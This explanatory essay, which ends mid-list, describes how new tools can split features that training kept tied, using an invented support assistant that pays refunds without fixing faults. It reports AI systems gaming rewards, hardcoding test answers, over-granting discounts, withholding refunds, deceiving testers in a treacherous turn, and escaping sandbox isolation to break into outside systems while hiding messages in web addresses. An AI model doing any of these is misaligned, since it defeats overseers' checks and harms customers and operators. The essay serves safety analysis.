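# When New Tools and Environments Separate Features That Training Kept Together

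## What it means for a new option to separate trained features

An AI system that learns from feedback picks up behavior that suits its training conditions. If two things always occur together in those conditions, the feedback cannot show which of them matters. If the system's operators later give it a new tool, internet access or a new environment, it may be able to have one without the other, and its behavior may change even though nobody has altered the system itself. The problem can arise for game-playing programs, language models that use software, and recommender systems that choose what people see in a feed.

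Suppose an internet provider trains a language model to help customers by chat. The assistant can only write messages, so it asks which lights are blinking on the router, suggests a restart, or explains a setting. At the end of each chat, the customer says whether the problem is solved, and during training, every customer who says yes has a working connection. Then the company adds a tool that issues refunds. A customer complains that the connection drops every evening. The assistant apologizes and refunds $30, and the customer says this solves the problem, although the connection still drops every evening.

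The case is invented, but companies often make this change. Decagon, which sells support software, says that a chatbot provides information, while its own agents process the refund. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risk, makes the general point that an outside service can carry out an operation the model could otherwise only describe, without changing the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

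### The terms, applied to the support assistant

An *agent* is a trained system that chooses actions, such as moves in a game, calls to software tools or rankings of content. Training adjusts the agent's parameters to raise its *reward*, a score that people or a program assign to its actions. The result is a *policy*, a rule that determines the agent's next action from what it has observed so far. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the agent practiced on and how common each one was. Developers usually train a language model first to predict large amounts of text, then *fine-tune* it by training it further on examples or ratings of the behavior they want. The provider's assistant learned its manner with customers mostly from fine-tuning, and its training distribution consists of chats in which it had no way to spend money.

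A *feature* is a property of the agent's behavior, or of its results, that training rewarded or that accompanied reward. "The problem is solved" and "the customer says the problem is solved" are both features. They are *tied features* because they occurred together in all or nearly all of training. Exceptions can occur because some customers type "yes, thanks" just to close the window. A *new option* is something the agent can do after deployment that it could not do, or never encountered, in training. A *separation* is a situation in which the agent can produce one tied feature without the other. A *shift* is a change in behavior in which the agent takes the separating option and drops one of the tied features.

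A separation can occur without a shift. Once the refund tool goes live, the assistant could get confirmation from many customers with a bad line without repairing it, but an assistant that keeps troubleshooting has not shifted. Some refunds don't separate the features. If the provider billed someone twice, the refund solves the problem, and the two features still occur together. Separation can also run in the other direction. If the company adds a tool that resets the line remotely, the assistant can fix a fault overnight for a customer who never writes back to confirm it. An assistant that gives up the confirmation and keeps the repair has also shifted, in a way most companies would welcome.

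Much of the literature calls an option an *affordance*, a term from Gibson's work in ecological psychology. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a chair, which affords sitting to a human but climbing to a toddler. Whether a tool is an option therefore depends partly on the agent, and a refund tool is not an option for a model too weak to fill in its fields. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes affordances from *permissions*, the authorizations a system has to use them. The refund tool is an affordance, and a rule that the assistant may refund up to $20 without a human's approval is a permission. Whoever decides whether to provide the tool can therefore also provide it with limits on its use.

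### Goal misgeneralization, and a narrower cause

The nearest established concept is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it by three conditions in the new setting: the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, its behavior does not fit that goal, and its behavior does fit another one. Behavior fits a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, whether or not the model represents the goal internally or desires it. In this sense, the support assistant can pursue the customer's "solved" without wanting anything.

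Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization for agents that learn from reward. Their reward function R: S × A × S → ℝ assigns a number to each step based on the state before it, the action, and the state after it. The agent misgeneralizes if some aspect of the environment changes and it earns little reward under R because, though still capable, it appears to optimize a different reward R′. They say this can happen only if training is varied enough to teach robust skills and some R′ correlates with R in training but diverges from it afterwards.

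Neither definition restricts what may change. In the main example of Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. The researchers then swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, and the agent followed it despite receiving penalties it could observe. The moves available to the agent had not changed. The same was true of the CoinRun agent, which kept running to the end of the game level after researchers had moved the coin it was supposed to collect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalizes this kind of change by keeping the set of actions A fixed and varying only the mix of game levels. In training, a small share α of the levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and after deployment a larger share β do. The worrying case is when α is close to zero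 and β is close to one.

The subject here is narrower because it covers only separations caused by a change in what the agent can do. Suppose the provider starts selling a router whose fault disappears after a restart and returns a week later. Customers now report success on the first day for problems that come back. Their reports no longer match whether the router is repaired, even though the assistant has no new tool. An assistant that kept recommending restarts and receiving thanks could fit the published definitions. The refund tool, by contrast, enlarges A or, more exactly, changes what an action accomplishes. The assistant could always have typed "I am refunding you $30", but in training that sentence moved no money.

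*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) contains an early statement of this narrower case. In its thought experiment, a cleaning robot's actual objective is to maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest dust to collect is on the floor, so the robot cleans well and scores well. In deployment, it finds a potted plant, whose soil is a richer source of dust, and stops doing its job. The example concerns machines that search for ways to satisfy an internal objective, which is a stronger assumption than Shah and colleagues need.

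New options are worth singling out because someone decides to add them. Whoever decides to connect the refund tool can test it first or refuse, while nobody at the provider decides which faults customers will have next year. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) similarly distinguish whether good behavior carries over to new *situations* from whether it carries over to a new *scaffold*, the software that turns a model's text into actions. They think the assumption that good behavior carries over to a new scaffold is the more neglected of the two, since standard fine-tuning methods mostly compare short text replies. They concede that the evidence against this assumption is still preliminary.

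### Failures that look like a shift

An assistant with a refund tool can go wrong simply by using it badly, such as by refunding the wrong account or misreading an invoice. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a mistake of this sort, which led a toilet-paper company to suspend its support agent in July 2026. An email with a typo had offered 24 rolls for $69.50 instead of 48, and the agent wrongly confirmed to a worried customer that the price was more than doubling. This looks like plain error, but the agent might also tend to agree with whatever customers believe, and a single case can't settle which explanation is right.

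Langosco and colleagues formalize this distinction. They compare two explanations of τ, the record of what the agent encountered and did: either it was maximizing some reward, or it was a device with no aim. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the intended reward is low and the first explanation makes the record more probable, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). At the provider, an incompetent assistant would give mistaken refunds more or less at random. An assistant whose goal had misgeneralized would give them to customers who are easy to placate and whose faults are hard to fix, and it would still troubleshoot as well as before if the company removed the refund tool.

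A shift is harder to distinguish from the effect of a reward that was wrong throughout training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates *incorrect* specifications, which favor the wrong behavior, from *underspecified* ones, which fit several goals equally well on the training data. Suppose the provider had based the reward only on the customer's word, and the assistant had learned during training to wear people down until they typed "fine, solved". That would be *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The two features would never have gone together in training, and the refund tool would only add an easier way to get the customer to say the problem was solved. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the feedback used to fine-tune language-model agents may reward the appearance of correctness.

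One case falls in between. Suppose the provider based rewards on what the customer said, and the customer was right in every training chat. Then every reward was deserved, and training would have produced the same assistant if engineers had tested each line themselves. The two grading methods give different results only if training continues after the tool arrives. A grader who relies on the customer's word will then reward the $30 refund and reinforce it, while an engineer who tests the line will not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a badly specified goal and misgeneralization can occur together, and this is one way they might.

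Outsiders often cannot tell whether a failure came from goal misgeneralization or an incorrect reward. According to Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, a summary of a CNBC report by Barbara Booth, a customer-service AI granted unauthorized refunds to get positive reviews. Todd, in *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking*, adds that this began after one refunded customer left a good review and continued for weeks. The incident closely resembles the hypothetical support case, but both accounts are second-hand. In Todd's telling, the company had also built the agent to seek good reviews, in which case an incorrect reward would explain most of its behavior. Even researchers with good access cannot always determine the cause. When the language model InstructGPT gave detailed advice on shoplifting, Shah and colleagues considered it a possible example of goal misgeneralization. They left the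 question open because the people rating its answers in training may sometimes have preferred the harmful ones.

A *jailbreak*, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young use the word, is an input that an adversary selects to make a system produce what its creators fine-tuned it not to produce. For example, a customer might get a double refund by pasting in a forged memo from head office that authorizes it. A shift to new tools or environments can lead to the same refund without any such input, even when the customer never mentioned money and only wanted the connection to work.

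In real deployments, these causes occur together. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month, with tools to search the web, message customers and change prices. Customers talked it into numerous discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model far too willing to grant requests. If so, this is close to the support case, because pleasing the user seldom costs the operator anything in a chat, but every needless discount costs a shop money. Other mistakes were incompetence, such as telling customers to pay into an account it had made up and pricing metal cubes without looking up what they cost. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, also tried to make it misbehave from the start. Without a comparison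 month in which the model had no control over prices, nobody can tell how much each cause contributed to the losses.

### Three questions in "how often?"

Before connecting the tool, the provider will want to know how often the assistant is going to pay people off in place of helping them. The answer is a product of three rates:

P(shift in a chat) = P(option arises) × P(agent notices it, if it arises) × P(agent takes it, if it notices)

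The option *arises* only in chats where a refund would satisfy the customer and leave the fault in place. How often this happens depends on the customers, the faults and the permissions, and hardly at all on the model. The agent *notices* the option if the refund plays a part in the computation that produces its reply. In a language model, this may be visible in the written reasoning. Whether the agent then *takes* the option depends on what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call propensity, a model's behavioral tendencies as opposed to its capabilities.

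A made-up example shows why the product alone is a poor guide. Suppose the provider handles 10,000 chats a month and the option arises in 2,000 of them. One assistant notices it in 1,000 chats and takes it in 5% of those, issuing 50 bad refunds. Another notices it in only 50 chats but takes it every time, so its monthly report shows the same total. If someone then adds a paragraph explaining refunds to the instructions, and both assistants start noticing the option in all 2,000 chats, the first will issue 100 bad refunds a month and the second 2,000.

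An agent can also take a while to notice a new option. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes an agent for which a simple strategy serves its designers and a complicated one does not. The agent behaves well until it has run long enough to come up with the complicated strategy, so good behavior in its first month is weak evidence of how it will behave later.

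Published demonstrations mostly show whether a model notices and takes a new option, because the experimenter makes the option arise. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the examples are little evidence of how likely it is in practice. They would like an estimate of what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when they vary at test time. That estimate would be valuable, but it wouldn't measure how many chats are affected, because a feature could cause a shift in behavior in every test and almost never vary in use.

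Models that face the same choice can differ a good deal in whether they take a new option. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a 2026 simulation of competing vending-machine businesses, Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The tempting option here was to withhold refunds, the reverse of the support case. Opus 5 had certainly noticed this option, because in one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. However, the totals can't be read as rates of withholding, since a shop that draws fewer complaints owes fewer refunds.

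## Why training does not settle which feature an agent pursues

Suppose the support assistant compares the actions open to it and takes the one with the highest score. Let A be 1 if the customer says the problem is solved and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 if the connection works and 0 otherwise. The assistant scores each action at

wA·A + wB·B − cost

where the cost stands for effort. The weights wA and wB only summarize how the assistant chooses.

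In training, A and B are always equal. Troubleshooting makes both 1 and carries a penalty of 0.4, so it scores wA + wB − 0.4, while doing nothing scores 0. The assistant therefore troubleshoots whenever wA + wB > 0.4. One assistant might put all its weight on the customer's word (wA = 1, wB = 0) and another on the connection (wA = 0, wB = 1). They would write the same chats and earn the same reward, as would any assistant whose weights add up to more than 0.4.

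Then the provider adds the refund tool. A refund gives A = 1 and B = 0 at a cost of 0.1, so the assistant switches to refunds when

wA − 0.1 > wA + wB − 0.4, or wB < 0.3.

The weight on the customer's word cancels, because the customer says "solved" either way. The choice then depends only on whether the weight on the repair is smaller than the effort a refund saves, which is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The four assistants below are indistinguishable in training.

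| wA | wB | Score for troubleshooting | Score for a refund | Choice once the tool arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Refund |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Troubleshoot |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | Troubleshoot |

More training of the same kind would not distinguish the two features. If harder faults raised the cost of troubleshooting to 0.8 and the assistant kept going, the provider would learn only that wA + wB exceeds 0.8, and nothing about wB alone. A chat in which the customer types "yes, thanks" just to close the window does separate the features, but it is informative only if the assistant could have predicted that reply and acted differently.

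The tool that resets the line remotely separates the features the other way, with A = 0 and B = 1. If it also costs 0.1, the assistant adopts it when wA < 0.3. An assistant with wA = 0.2 and wB = 0.25 would adopt either tool if it had only that one. If a company gave it the remote reset first and liked the result, the company could infer only that wB is above 0.1, which isn't enough to show that refunds would be safe.

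An option can also provide more of a feature than training did. Suppose a larger refund also gets the customer to write a glowing review, so that A = 2. An assistant then switches when wB < wA + 0.3. The assistant with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 turned down the ordinary refund, but it chooses the larger one, which scores 0.9 against 0.6 for troubleshooting.

### From a threshold to a rate

Some faults take one restart to fix and others take an hour, so the effort a refund saves varies from chat to chat. If the saving is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and wB = 0.3, the assistant switches in the 70% of noticed cases where the saving is above 0.3. If it notices the option in 20% of the cases where it arises, it switches in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of all cases where the option arises. For a provider with 2,000 such chats a month, that means 280 bad refunds a month.

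The calculation assumes that an assistant's chance of noticing an alternative does not depend on how much the alternative would save. But it might, for example if the assistant starts looking for alternatives only when a repair gets difficult. If the 20% of cases in which it notices an alternative are those with the largest savings, it switches in all of them, and the overall rate is 20%. If they are those with the smallest savings, it never switches. The same weights and rate of noticing can therefore produce any overall switching rate from 0% to 20%.

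A higher weight on the repair lowers the rate, but even with wB = 0.9, the assistant still switches in a tenth of the cases it notices. It would pass any trial in which the refund saved a moderate amount of effort, so experiments that vary how much effort honest work takes are more informative than a single trial.

### More options, more problems

The legal scholar John Danaher described what he called the "safety test objection" to AI catastrophe scenarios, which is that developers can test an AI in a constrained environment before they release it. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, replies with an analogy to drawing balls from barrels. Random draws from one barrel support statistical guarantees about later draws from that barrel but not about draws from a different one, though they may still be informative if the barrels are similar. Under the heading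 "more options, more problems", the article gives specific reasons to doubt that the test and release environments are similar when an agent gains options.

Its formula uses V for what humans value and U for the utility function the AI's behavior maximizes. V is 0 if nobody runs the AI at all. P and Q are the probabilities that the AI and its programmers, respectively, assign to outcomes. At time t, the AI chooses from a narrow set of policies Π₁, and at a later time u, from a wider set Π₂. Call π₁ the policy in Π₁ with the highest expected U, among those the AI has worked out how to carry out, and π₂ the corresponding policy in Π₂. The problem occurs when

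E_Q,t(V | π₁) > 0

E_P,t(V | π₁) > 0

E_P,u(V | π₂) < 0

At first, the programmers and the AI both expect a result that humans would like. Later, U is unchanged, but the AI picks the best policy from the wider set and expects a result that is worse for humans than having no AI. At the provider, Π₁ contains only ways of chatting, and the best policy for an assistant with a low wB is to troubleshoot. Π₂ adds refunds, and the new best policy costs $30 each time and leaves customers with bad lines.

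The last inequality requires more than a shift in behavior. An assistant that issues needless refunds in 14% of the tempting cases may still be worth running, so V can stay above 0 even though the behavior has shifted.

Arbital says the set of policies typically widens because the agent becomes more intelligent, though new material capabilities can also widen it. A provider could therefore widen the set without adding any tools, by replacing the assistant's model with one that finds uses for the refund tool that the old model missed.

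The article's running example is an AI whose behavior maximizes smiles. While it is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its job well. With more options, it could administer heroin or fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. One reason to expect this change is that the AI learned its goal from data covering only the early options. Another is that programmers patch the failures they see. In one version, they stop the AI from tickling people, but the underlying tendency remains and comes back in another form. At the provider, a ban on refunds could lead the assistant to offer free months of service instead.

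A further reason is what the article calls *Goodhart's Curse*. If U matches V imperfectly, searching for the highest U tends to select options that U overrates, and a wider search includes more of these options. Suppose each new tool independently has a 5% chance of giving the assistant an easier way to satisfy customers without helping them. With 20 tools, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

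Arbital classes deliberate deception separately, as a *treacherous turn*. In the formula, only the middle inequality changes, to E_P,t(V | π₁) < 0. The programmers still expect a good outcome from the current policy, but the AI already expects a bad one and behaves well because it predicts that they would otherwise correct it. A deceptive support assistant would have planned during training to pay customers off once it could, and would have troubleshot diligently to reach that point. The weighted model doesn't require such planning. An assistant with wB = 0.1 can troubleshoot for years without considering refunds, then switch to issuing them the day they become possible.

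If the provider tests the refund tool on simulated customers, an assistant that merely has a low wB will issue refunds and reveal the problem, but a deceptive one that recognizes the test will not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared testing a deceptive system to asking a suspected con man for five-dollar bills before trusting him with billions. The test is worthless because honest people and con men would both hand over the bills. In the weighted model, good behavior in training is equally uninformative, since it is as probable with wB = 0.1 as with wB = 0.9, but the provider can solve this by testing with the tool.

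### How much behavior reveals about a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. Several reward functions usually fit, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort the ambiguity into two kinds. Some of it is *representational*. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, does not change what the agent would do in any environment. (A reward that is the same everywhere also fits any behavior, so no observation can exclude it.) The rest is *experimental*, meaning that two rewards fit the behavior seen so far but would lead to different behavior in some other environment. The four assistants in the table differ in this second way.

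Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may find only x rewarding, or it may also find another square, y, less rewarding than x and pass through it when it lies on a shortest path. Its behavior in the original maze fits both explanations. In a maze with different walls, the agent's route shows that y has value. In a third maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

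The choice of mazes therefore matters more than the amount of data from any one of them. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, Amin and Singh made one square worth 10 points, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze had an average error of more than 5 points on the square it judged worst. They also prove that if an experimenter can set the environment's dynamics freely, the number of experiments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed. The experimenter runs a binary search, offering the agent a choice between a state and a gamble on the best and worst states, then adjusting the odds based on its choice.

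The provider could search for wB in the same way. It would offer a refund that saves 0.5 units of effort and, if the assistant declined, try one that saves 0.75. If wB lies between 0 and 1, seven such trials would locate it to within 0.01. This works only if the assistant chooses consistently and behaves in trials as it does with real customers. A thousand trials in which A and B still occurred together would not narrow the range of possible values for wB.

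According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most earlier methods were designed to copy good behavior in the environments shown, not to generalize to new tasks. A good copy of an expert's chats is enough for a provider that never adds a tool.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove how large the ambiguity can become when the dynamics change. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. Call them τ₁ in training and τ₂ after deployment. For a true reward R₁ and any function L(s, a) that assigns a number to each action in each state, there is another reward, R₂, that gives every action the same expected reward as R₁ under τ₁. Under τ₂, the expected reward from R₂ equals L(s, a) wherever the dynamics differ. Many kinds of training data,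 including the behavior of an optimal agent, fit R₁ and R₂ equally well. Because L can be any function, these data don't constrain the expected reward under τ₂ where the dynamics differ.

The proof relies on the reward depending on the state an action leads to. Training data do not determine, for example, the reward for a state in which the assistant's promise of a refund has moved money. The ambiguity can arise even without a new outcome. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 for both states has the same average as a reward of 3 for the first and −1 for the second. If a new tool makes the second state 90% likely, the averages are then 1 and −0.6.

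The theorem shows that a badly wrong reward can fit the data, but not how likely a learning algorithm is to arrive at one. This particular ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the current state and action, and not on the resulting state. That exception helps little with a refund tool, because the tool's purpose is to change what an action leads to. Skalse and colleagues also note that combining data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity, which fits with Amin and Singh's result and is part of the case for training on varied environments.

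These results concern people or programs that infer a reward from data, but the provider wants to know what the assistant itself has learned. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls the two problems partially analogous and adds a difficulty peculiar to trained agents. Suppose that in training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. Someone studying the data could tell from the delay that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light both press as often as they can, and training selects agents by what they do. So the agent may have learned to maximize button presses even when the data identify light as the right goal.

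### What else influences the weights

If many pairs of weights fit the training data, the learning algorithm's *inductive bias*, its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others, helps determine which pair the agent ends up with. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives reasons to expect a bias toward proxies. An agent that pursues a convenient proxy doesn't have to work out what leads to the real goal in each case. The proxy may also take less information to describe. The customer's "solved" appears in the chat, while the agent has to infer the state of the line from it, so this argument favors a high wA.

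There are also far more proxies than intended goals, so the paper concludes that most agents of the kind it considers would pursue a proxy if they did well in training. This step is weaker because a count of possible goals gives a probability only if training is about equally likely to produce each of them, and nobody has shown that it is.

In language models, however, the tendencies acquired from predicting text still strongly influence behavior after further training, according to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). The paper adds that the goals developers intend may start with an advantage because the model already has a clear concept of them. For example, training on millions of repair forums gives a model a concept of fixing a connection. How much this raises wB is an empirical question.

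That post also describes a goal that can survive training only because the agent lacks an option. A coding agent might want to raise the reward number stored in a log file. If its best available method is to pass the tests, it also earns the reward used in training, which strengthens the goal. If it could edit the file, it would raise the number that way and earn no training reward for doing so. An agent without access to the file can therefore finish training with this goal intact, and an engineer who later grants access for debugging separates the logged number from the training reward.

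### Habits instead of maximization

The weighted model and Arbital's formula both assume that the agent compares its options. But training may instead have produced a set of habits. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and need not make the agent want reward. A robot rewarded for tidying up might acquire the pattern "if there is trash near the center of view, grab it". The support assistant might likewise have learned to ask about the router's lights whenever a customer mentions a dropped connection. No habit from its fine-tuning involves the refund tool, so on this account adding the tool changes little by itself.

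Turner's argument applies to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and do not build a model of the environment. Turner mainly disputes the idea that agents will seek the reward signal for its own sake, but still expects a capable agent to pursue something that went along with reward in the past. The essay also includes an example of tied features. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting agents for reward also selects them for reaching red objects. The essay therefore weakens the assumption of maximizing and supports the claim that training does not settle what an agent pursues.

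One reply is that a simple training method can still produce an agent that plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* cites experiments in which neural networks learned to run their own optimization algorithms. Claude Opus 5's behavior in the vending-machine simulation is also some evidence, because its reasoning about refund emails looks more like weighing an option than following a habit. However, written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced an action.

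*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a reason to expect training to favor general motivations over specific habits. An agent's specific habits don't help in an unfamiliar training environment. If the agent still knows which actions would earn reward, training strengthens whatever general motivation led it to take them. This happens more often when training is more varied. But the post also acknowledges that developers may use only a handful of kinds of reward, in which case a *kludge*, a patchwork of narrower motivations, could earn the highest reward too. The provider's assistant, which was fine-tuned for a single sort of chat, is a good candidate for a kludge, more so than an agent that practiced on thousands of different tasks.

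An agent may also value several features at once, which can protect against a shift. Let C be 1 if the company keeps its money, with weight wC. A refund now gives up both B and C, so the assistant switches only if wB + wC < 0.3. Weights of 0.2 on each would prevent the switch. But the assistant could not spend money in training, so C was always 1. Its behavior there put a lower limit on wA + wB but did not constrain wC.

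The weights may also depend on the context. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions a model, studied by Anthropic researchers, that pursued reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved as intended in chats. If the provider's assistant has a high wB in conversation and a low wB when it fills in forms, a conversation-only test will overestimate how carefully it handles the refund form.

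### What each account predicts

An assistant that maximizes a weighted sum changes its behavior as soon as it notices the refund tool, but only where the saving exceeds wB. It issues more refunds as faults become harder to fix, and stops if the refund form takes longer to complete than the repair. The wording of a complaint matters only if it affects the likely result. If another tool later requires even less effort, the assistant uses that one. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* similarly predicts that a competent reward-seeking agent has an incentive to use creative new methods when they become available, whereas a kludge tuned to training conditions is unlikely to pursue highly unprecedented strategies competently.

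A habit-driven assistant mostly keeps troubleshooting. When it does issue a refund, it does so because the situation resembles one it already knows. Internet text contains many scenes in which a clerk placates a furious customer with money, so the assistant might refund angry customers whose fault needs only a restart, yet spend an hour troubleshooting a polite customer's line. Its choice between refund and repair would then depend on the customer's mood and have almost nothing to do with how much a refund would save.

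The provider could distinguish the accounts by varying the difficulty of the fault while keeping the customer's tone the same, and then doing the reverse. Most real agents will probably respond to both difficulty and tone. The result would affect what to do next, because a maximizer's threshold can help predict its response to a new tool, at least if the tool separates the same features, while knowing one habit is little help in predicting the response to a new tool. A habit-driven assistant that passes at first may also change if training continues after release, because one accidental refund that earns a good rating makes the next more likely.

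### The contraception analogy

Writers on AI risk often illustrate the problem with evolution. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, and for most of human history sex and offspring were closely tied. Contraception let people have sex without having children, and many did. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* uses a more general version, in which people who decide not to have children may be pursuing their own goals at the expense of evolution's. In a footnote, the authors write that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

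Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs, because people today learn their values in the modern environment from birth. On this view, modern humans should be compared to an assistant trained with a refund tool from the start, rather than one given the tool after training. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Pope adds that evolution could shape only the brain's learning process and reward circuits, whereas AI training adjusts the system's values and thinking directly. Selection also could not have made ancestral humans care about genetic fitness, since they had no concept of it, whereas a language model does have a concept of a working connection.

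*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that explaining one historical development doesn't rule out all use of evolution as evidence, and that the same standard would exclude most arguments from comparable cases. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* continues the dispute, criticizing Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for basing predictions about AI on an analogy with natural selection.

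Pope's objection is a good reason not to use human birth rates to estimate how often shifts occur in AI systems. The objection applies less well to people who were already adults when the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. Their desires had formed without the pill, and many changed their behavior within a few years. Many also stopped taking it when they wanted a child, as one would expect of people who put some weight on both features.

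## How to list the features a new option could separate

People can work out on paper which features a new option would separate, even if the training records don't show how much weight an agent puts on each of two tied features. They need those records, a description of the new setup, and a table with a row for each way of using the option.

Suppose a software company has trained an agent to fix bugs. In each training run, the agent received a bug report and a copy of the code on an isolated virtual computer with no network connection. It could read and run the tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves correctly, but it could not edit them. It earned a reward if every test passed, and a second model rated the agent's summary for the user. The company now wants to give the agent web search so it can read documentation, and write access to the test folder so it can add new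 tests.

### The features and their exceptions

The list starts with whatever the reward, ratings or filters depended on, here passing tests and a high rating from the second model for the summary. Next to each item, someone writes down what the company wanted it to indicate. Passing tests should indicate that the bug is fixed, and a high rating should indicate that the summary describes the work accurately.

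Other features accompanied reward only because the agent had no alternative. The easiest way to find them is to go through the restrictions of the training setup and ask what each one guaranteed. The tests were read-only, so they checked the same things at the end of a run as at the start. The agent had no network access, so it had to work out each fix itself, and the company's code stayed private. Following the instructions it saw also always meant doing what the user wanted. No grader measured these features, so a list copied from the grading code would omit them.

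The next step is to search the training records for runs in which one feature of a pair occurred without the other, and count them. Suppose 40,000 runs earned a reward. Engineers inspect 300 of them at random and find that the agent fixed the bug every time. If 1% of the rewarded runs had left the bug in place, a sample that size would have caught at least one of them about 95% of the time. But 1% of 40,000 is 400 runs, so the records could still contain hundreds of exceptions. The engineers then search for code that mentions the exact inputs used in the tests, and find 60 runs in which the agent had written in the expected answers. A random sample of 300 would miss all 60 about 64% of the time.

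For each exception, the engineers should record whether the agent could have acted differently and which feature earned the reward. All 60 of these runs earned a reward, so they trained the agent to pass tests without fixing bugs. If graders had caught the trick and withheld the reward, the same 60 runs would be evidence that training had discouraged it.

Such exceptions also appear in real training records. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and training had reinforced them. OpenAI established this afterwards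 with a monitor it had improved using hindsight, and a search of this kind mostly finds what somebody already suspects.

### What the agent can newly do

The third step is to list the new options. The list should include tools and permissions, but also network access, memory that lasts between runs, contact with other agents, longer runs and new kinds of content. With longer runs, an agent that had to stop after an hour may now have time to try thousands of guesses. Memory could let it carry an answer from one task to another. Web pages are a new kind of content for the bug-fixing agent, and some contain instructions written by strangers.

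Each entry should describe what the agent can do with the option, which may go beyond its intended use. A tool that opens any web address can also send information out, because the address can contain text. OpenAI found agents passing messages to one another in much the same way.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of capability. A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do given any set of affordances. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it can do with the affordances it has now, and its *reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with affordances it can obtain from its current situation. In the paper's example, a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can still get the sum if it has a web browser, by using an online calculator. The inventory should therefore include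 whatever the agent could obtain by using a new option, such as programs to download, accounts to open and passwords that someone has left in public.

### Crossing the two lists

The last step is to ask, for each pair of tied features, whether a new option produces one without the other. An option may produce A without B but not B without A, so each pair needs two questions. Ten features make 45 pairs, or 90 questions per option. It is quicker to describe one way of using the option and mark each feature as kept or lost. For instance, deleting a failing test keeps "the tests pass" and loses "the bug is fixed". Each separation found this way gets a row in the table.

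Five questions help to rank the rows:

1. Can the agent reach the option? This depends on permissions and infrastructure, and on how often a suitable situation comes up.
2. Will the agent notice it? The bug-fixing agent opens the test folder on every task, so it will hardly overlook the tests, but it might never come across an obscure setting.
3. Is it cheaper than the intended route? Cost includes time, effort and the risk of failure. If the agent cannot solve a task at all, nearly any alternative is cheaper. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves were ones that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.
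4. Does anything suggest that the agent values the feature it would lose? The best evidence of a high weight is a past case in which the agent went to some trouble to keep the feature when it could have dropped it.
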